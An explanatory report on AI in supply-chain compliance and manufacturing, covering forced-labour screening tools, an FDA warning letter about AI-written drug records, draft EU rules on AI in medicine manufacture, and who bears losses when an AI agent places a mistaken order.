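Companies use risk-scoring tools to search supplier names, ownership records and shipping data for links to Xinjiang. CBP uses software in a similar way to select shipments for inspection, and has bought supply chain mapping software from Altana. Neither score determines whether a shipment is legal. An importer with a low score from its own tool still needs the documents, because the score is an estimate and the law requires proof about particular goods.

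These tools can miss suppliers because international shipping records don't cover sales within China. If a mill in eastern China gets cotton from Xinjiang by rail and exports yarn to Vietnam, the records may show only the yarn. False matches are also common, because different Chinese names can look identical in the Latin alphabet. A reviewer can usually resolve a doubtful match by comparing the companies' Chinese names, addresses and 18-character registration codes.

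Suppose a company screens 5,000 suppliers, of which 25 have a real link. Its tool flags 20 of those 25 and 2% of the others, which adds about 100 false matches. About one alert in six is real. If each alert takes two hours to investigate at $60 an hour, all 120 cost about $14,400.

A more sensitive setting might find 24 of the 25 but also flag 10% of the other suppliers, or about 498. Investigating the extra 402 alerts would cost about $48,000 and reveal four more real links, at about $12,000 each. A company could easily lose more than that on one detained container. But if it dropped every supplier with an alert without investigating, at a replacement cost of $10,000 each, the extra 398 false matches would cost it almost $4 million. Many lawful suppliers would also lose a customer. A sensitive tool is therefore worthwhile only if the company has enough people to investigate its alerts.

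This calculation leaves out the harm to people forced to work. It also assumes the company will eventually discover missed links, but goods made with forced labour may pass through customs undetected. A company that judges its tool only by detained shipments will therefore underestimate how much the tool misses.

### The EU's forced labour regulation

The EU has adopted a wider ban, Regulation (EU) 2024/3015, which will apply from 14 December 2027. It covers products made with forced labour anywhere in the world, including the EU, and also bans their export. The authorities must establish that forced labour was used, whereas an importer of Xinjiang goods into the US must disprove it.

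The European Commission will lead investigations when the suspected forced labour is outside the EU, and national authorities will do so when it is in their own country. Before opening an investigation, they will ask the company what it has done to find and prevent forced labour. The company will normally have 30 working days to reply. If the company refuses to cooperate, the authority can decide on the evidence it already has. If the authority finds a violation, it can ban the product and order the company to withdraw it from sale and dispose of it. Customs services will stop banned products at the border.

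The regulation does not require companies to use a screening tool, nor does it create a general duty to investigate suppliers. A dated record of alerts, and of what people did about them, could help a company answer the authority's questions. It could also count against the company if it showed that the tool flagged a supplier in March and nobody had looked at the alert by October.

### When an AI agent wrote the drug records

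The clearest US example of a regulator faulting reliance on AI comes from medicine manufacturing. In October 2025, FDA inspected a small Michigan manufacturer, which told inspectors that it used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. In a warning letter the following April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), FDA said that the company had to review these documents to make sure they were accurate and met the manufacturing rules. By failing to do so, the company broke a regulation that makes its quality unit responsible for approving specifications and procedures.

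The company had also sold drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably makes the intended product. It told inspectors it had not known of this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. Checking each AI-written document for mistakes might not have exposed this gap, since every document could have been accurate while a required one was missing. The quality unit needed a list of legal requirements from an independent source, such as the regulations.

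If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. This could mean that when a manufacturer uses AI to write the purity limits for an ingredient it buys, the quality unit, and not just the buyer, has to clear those limits before they go to suppliers.

AI was only one of the company's problems. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. The company might well have broken the rules without AI. The letter isn't a court ruling, and FDA did not object to the use of AI as such. A lawyer quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) made the same point. Earlier FDA warning letters about AI mainly concerned whether an AI system was itself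 a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

FDA also issued draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of medicines. It recommends that companies define the question the model will answer, assess the risk of a wrong answer, and gather enough evidence to trust the model for that use. The warning letter relied on manufacturing regulations that already apply to every drug manufacturer.

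### The EU's unfinished Annex 22

The EU has drafted specific rules for AI in medicine manufacture, known as Annex 22, but they do not appear to be final. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, and IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), updated on 19 October 2026, still describes the text as a draft. Scilife, a vendor of quality management software, explains that until the annex takes effect, manufacturers have to follow the existing rules on computerised systems, which apply whatever the technology.

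The draft covers models used in critical work that affects patients, product quality or data reliability. It allows models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input, but says manufacturers should not use generative AI, including language models, or systems that keep learning during use. Manufacturers could therefore use a fixed model to inspect vials for cracks, but not a language model to decide whether a batch passes. In less critical work, they could use language models if a qualified person was responsible for checking that each output was suitable.

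Many respondents to the consultation opposed a ban on particular technologies and wanted the limits to depend on the intended use and its risk, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing the exclusion and planned a workshop on the subject for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

The draft's restriction has a practical basis, since inspectors can repeat a test on a fixed model and expect the same result. But a model can make the same mistake every time, so repeatability alone doesn't make it safe. A ban on language models would also apply equally to a model that decides alone and one whose every output an expert checks against laboratory results. If the final text puts more weight on intended use, companies will have to show that such expert checks work.

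The draft would require manufacturers to use test data that the developers had not used in training, and staff who were independent of the model's development. They would also have to report results for subgroups. Suppose a vial inspection system finds 99% of 900 vials containing particles but only 60% of 100 cracked ones. Its overall detection rate of 95.1% would not show that it missed 40 of the cracked vials. The system would also have to mark a vial as undecided when its confidence fell below a set threshold, and the manufacturer would have to monitor whether new vials still resembled those in the tests.

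The draft also covers companies that test a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. They would have to define that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the reviewer's training and performance as they would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, someone might have to check every output.

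## Who bears the loss when a wrong output gets through?

Suppose a shop chain's AI agent orders 1,200 units of a product at €20 each instead of 120. The supplier's system accepts within seconds, and nobody at either company notices until the lorry arrives. The bill is €24,000 instead of €2,400. The chain can try to cancel the order, claim against the agent's vendor, or claim against the employee who was supposed to watch the agent. All three options are usually weak, so most of the loss stays with the company that ran the agent.

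### Can the buyer cancel the order?

In the United States, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two companies' software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. A computer programmed to order goods for a company counts as the company's tool, so its order binds the company as if an employee had typed it.

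Under the Act, a person who mistypes an order on a seller's website can sometimes undo it, but this right doesn't cover mistakes by a company's own software. The Act also says that if two companies have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that company can escape the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. For example, if the chain and the supplier had agreed to confirm every order above 500 units and the supplier skipped this step, the chain could probably refuse the 1,200 units. Without such an agreement, the chain has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

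The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, from UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade law commission, similarly attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. An optional article releases the user from responsibility if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The Model Law is a template for national laws and has no force until a country adopts it.

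If the chain's last hundred orders were all between 100 and 140 units, the supplier should probably have suspected a mistake. The other condition, that the chain could not reasonably have expected the order, may be harder to meet. If the chain's own tests showed that the agent sometimes places panic orders, the chain could reasonably have expected one. Skipping the tests would not necessarily help, because the condition depends on what the chain could reasonably have expected, not on what it actually expected.

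The best-known court case about software errors is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, trading software made several trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, which had profited from them, sued. Four judges, a majority of the court, held Quoine liable for reversing the trades unilaterally, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

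The majority looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software knew. Quoine needed to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept such an offer, and had tried to take advantage of such a mistake. According to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), the programmer did not have that knowledge. Anything the programmer learned before the contract was formed would also have counted, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*.

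The chain would struggle to meet this test, since a programmer who sets up software to accept orders at list price is probably not trying to profit from mistakes. It would have a better case if someone running the supplier's software had seen the order and let the software accept it. The programs in the case were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Courts may reason differently about AI agents, whose programmers can't predict every action.

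Even if the contract stands, the chain may not lose the full €21,600 it paid for the surplus. If the chain refuses the extra 1,080 units, the supplier can often claim only what it loses. Reselling them for €16 each would leave a loss of €4,320, plus handling costs. If the products carried the chain's own brand, the supplier might not be able to resell them at all.

### Agreeing in advance on unexpected orders

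Companies can settle these questions before an order goes wrong. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for doing so. The European Law Institute had not yet approved this May 2026 draft.

One clause defines an outcome as unexpected if it falls outside limits stated in the contract. With a limit of 500 units, the order for 1,200 would be unexpected, but an order for 480 would not, even if the right quantity was 48. Another definition depends on what the companies could reasonably expect, which might cover both orders but leaves more room for argument.

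Most of the draft's options for rejecting an unexpected order require prompt notice, and under one of them a buyer who gives notice late has to accept the order. A chain that finds such orders only in a monthly audit could therefore lose the protection it negotiated.

The companies can also list the systems they may use. In one version, a buyer that uses an unlisted system bears the effects of that system's actions and must compensate the supplier for any resulting loss. The buyer may also lose the right to reject unexpected orders. Before replacing its agent with a newer one, the chain would need to check whether the list covers the new agent.

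### Claims against the software vendor

UNCITRAL's model law does not deal with claims against software providers, so the chain has to rely mainly on its contract with the vendor. The chain first has to show that the vendor broke a promise. Vendors commonly promise that software will work as documented, which is different from promising that its orders will be right. Many AI developers also tell users to check the outputs. If the chain has heavily customised the software, as Nike did with i2's, it may be hard to prove whose work caused the fault.

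Even when the vendor is at fault, business software contracts commonly limit its liability to about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. Suppose the chain pays €30,000 a year, and a faulty update makes the agent place tenfold orders for 40 products. If each order costs the chain €4,320 and the overfull warehouse causes €100,000 in lost profits, the total loss is €272,800. The chain would recover at most €30,000, or 11% of its loss.

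Some countries restrict these limits on compensation. English courts, for example, can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a vendor's standard terms. The chain could also negotiate a more specific promise, for example that the agent will never order more than five times a product's average weekly sales. An order above that level would then be a breach in itself, though the limit on compensation might still apply.

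Vendors sometimes accept more liability. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers if someone sues them for copyright infringement over material its AI produced. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) suggest in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that such a promise can encourage customers to adopt the software and give Microsoft a reason to invest in preventing infringement.

### What the EU's product liability rules cover

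The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Software counts as a product even if customers use it over the internet, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, but information alone does not.

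Only natural persons, not companies, can claim under the directive. The European Parliament lists the damage covered as death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes. A chain with 1,080 unwanted units has suffered none of this damage, so any claim it has falls under contract or other national law.

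If a defect in temperature-monitoring software lets spoiled chicken reach a shop and a customer falls ill, the customer could claim against the software's manufacturer under the directive. The limit in the vendor's contract with the chain would not apply to that claim. The chain could not use the directive to recover the value of the spoiled chicken.

The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive that, according to De Chiara and colleagues, would have presumed AI operators to be at fault for many kinds of damage. It later withdrew the proposal.

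### Claims against the employee

Employment law often prevents the chain from recovering much from the planner who missed the order. In the Netherlands, employees generally pay only for damage they cause on purpose or through deliberate recklessness. German courts usually spare an employee who was slightly careless and divide the loss between employer and employee if the carelessness was more serious. English law allows an employer to sue a careless employee in principle, but few planners could repay €172,800 for 40 surplus orders. The planner is more likely to lose a bonus or a job, which recovers little of the company's loss.

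### Should developers pay instead?

The company that uses the system usually bears its own trading losses. De Chiara and colleagues use a mathematical model to examine whether the developer or the operator (the professional who uses the system) should pay when an AI error harms someone else.

Suppose a buyer at a car parts retailer is deciding whether to switch to a cheaper supplier of brake pads. If we take the paper's illustrative numbers in units of €10,000, switching gains €40,000. But there is a 30% chance that the new pads are faulty, which would cause €200,000 of harm to motorists and €40,000 of damage to the buyer's reputation. Without more information, switching is a bad idea, because the expected harm of €72,000 (30% of €240,000) exceeds the gain.

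An AI system assesses the new supplier. It is always right unless it hallucinates, in which case its answer is no better than a coin toss. The buyer can pay €2,000 for a check that exposes 80% of hallucinations. The developer can invest in making hallucinations rarer, but the buyer can't see how much it has invested.

If the operator is liable, the buyer takes the full €240,000 into account and checks whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer has no reason to improve the system, because customers can't see the improvement and so won't pay more for it.

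If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest in reducing hallucinations, since each percentage point saves it about €300 in expected compensation per decision (30% × 1% × ½ × €200,000). But the buyer now risks only their reputation, an expected cost of €12,000 against a gain of €40,000, so they switch whenever the AI approves the supplier, without checking.

The main result is that operator liability can be better overall only if it makes the operator check and the technology's starting accuracy is neither very low nor very high. With these numbers, it is better when starting accuracy is between about 57% and 83%. Below that range, the system is too unreliable for anyone to use, and above it, further investment by the developer is worth more than the operator's checks.

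If the operator would not check the output anyway, making them liable removes the developer's reason to invest and has no benefit. Operator liability may not be needed to deter reckless decisions either, because in the model, a liable developer that expects reckless use can charge so much that nobody buys the system.

Better checking can also reduce the developer's incentive to invest in accuracy. If a buyer's checks catch 80% of hallucinations, the developer's €300 saving falls to €60. De Chiara and colleagues show that the developer may then choose an inefficiently low level of accuracy.

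### A planner who cannot see inside the system

In the model, checking can be worthwhile only if

m / k ≥ q(H + R) / (V × [q(H + R) − V])

Here m is the share of hallucinations that a check exposes, and k is the cost of the check. V is the gain from the risky choice, q is the chance that it turns out badly, H is the harm to others, and R is the damage to the operator's reputation. In the brake pad example, the left-hand side is 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2) and the right-hand side is about 0.56, so the check easily meets the condition.

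A planner who sees only a score and a fluent paragraph may catch far fewer errors. If the check catches 10% of hallucinations for the same €2,000, the left-hand side falls to 0.5 and checking is not worthwhile at any level of accuracy. Developer liability is then always at least as good as operator liability. For checking to be worthwhile at some level of accuracy, the catch rate would have to be above about 11%. Huang and colleagues estimated a rate of 9% for one clinician, though that estimate is uncertain.

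One compromise would make the developer liable if the operator checked the output, and the operator liable otherwise. De Chiara and colleagues find that this can lead to too much checking, some of it done only to shift liability. A court would also need proof that a check took place.

The tenfold order differs from the brake pads because the chain itself suffers the loss, so it has the same incentives as under operator liability without any special rule. But losing money doesn't enable the company's planner to find errors they couldn't find before, and the vendor still has little reason to invest.

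This would change if customers could see how accurate a system is. The developer could then charge more for a more accurate one, and operator liability would lead to efficient investment in the model. Independent test results could therefore give developers some of the incentive that liability would otherwise provide.

These results are theoretical. The model has a single developer and assumes that both sides can pay for any harm, which may not be true of a small vendor. It also assumes that operators correctly judge the value of checking, unlike many people in experiments on automation bias.

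### Whom people hold responsible

People's judgements about responsibility also affect who suffers after a mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a team of either two people or a person and an AI system that had made a mistake with bank loans. The story did not reveal which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the person was fully responsible.

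| Mistake | Whom the participant judged | Person's score with an AI partner | Person's score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, first experiment | Themselves | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial information | Another employee | about 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that customers could not afford | Themselves | 59 | 48 |
| Discrimination, fourth experiment | Another employee | 64 | 55 |
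| Discrimination, fourth experiment | Themselves | 56 | 45 |

People consistently assigned more responsibility to the person when the partner was an AI, by about 7 to 14 points, even when they were judging themselves. This seems to be partly because they saw the AI as less free to choose its actions. In the second experiment, this perception statistically accounted for about 44% of the difference.

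Nyilasy and colleagues consider an even split the neutral answer, because the stories gave no reason to blame either member. That is debatable, since an AI system can't pay compensation or lose its job, and some participants may have chosen the person because someone had to answer for the mistake. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and participants only imagined the situation. None of the experiments involved supply chains.

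The results of Nyilasy and colleagues may be consistent with those of Wiles and colleagues, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Wiles and colleagues found that some managers took less responsibility for the work of an "AI employee" than for that of an AI tool, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. People may blame an AI employee more than an AI tool but less than a human colleague.

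### Blame without the power to prevent a fault

Critics of human oversight argue that reviewers can be blamed for faults they could not have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. A planner might approve the order for 1,200 units after a two-minute review, with no access to the stock count and no authority to stop the agent. The company can point to the planner's approval, and the vendor can say that its software only made a recommendation.

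The experiments suggest that many people would accept this account, because they already tend to hold the human responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that it can lead to unfair blame and stop an organisation from learning from its failures. If the company dismisses the planner but leaves the faulty stock feed in place, the next planner will probably approve a similar order.

Somebody must answer for the loss, because if the company, vendor and planner could all blame the software, suppliers would go unpaid and nobody would have a reason to fix the fault. UNCITRAL's model law reflects this concern by treating automated systems as tools with no will of their own, so a company isn't excused for breaking a contract merely because it used one.

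This reply is convincing about the company, but it doesn't justify blaming the last person to approve the order. Whoever is held responsible needs the authority to change the time limit, repair the stock feed or switch off the agent, and a planner often can't do any of these. A planner who ignored an obvious warning may still deserve some blame. To find out how obvious it was, the company could show ten other planners the same order on the same screen, with the same two minutes to decide. If eight of them also approve it, replacing the first planner is unlikely to help.
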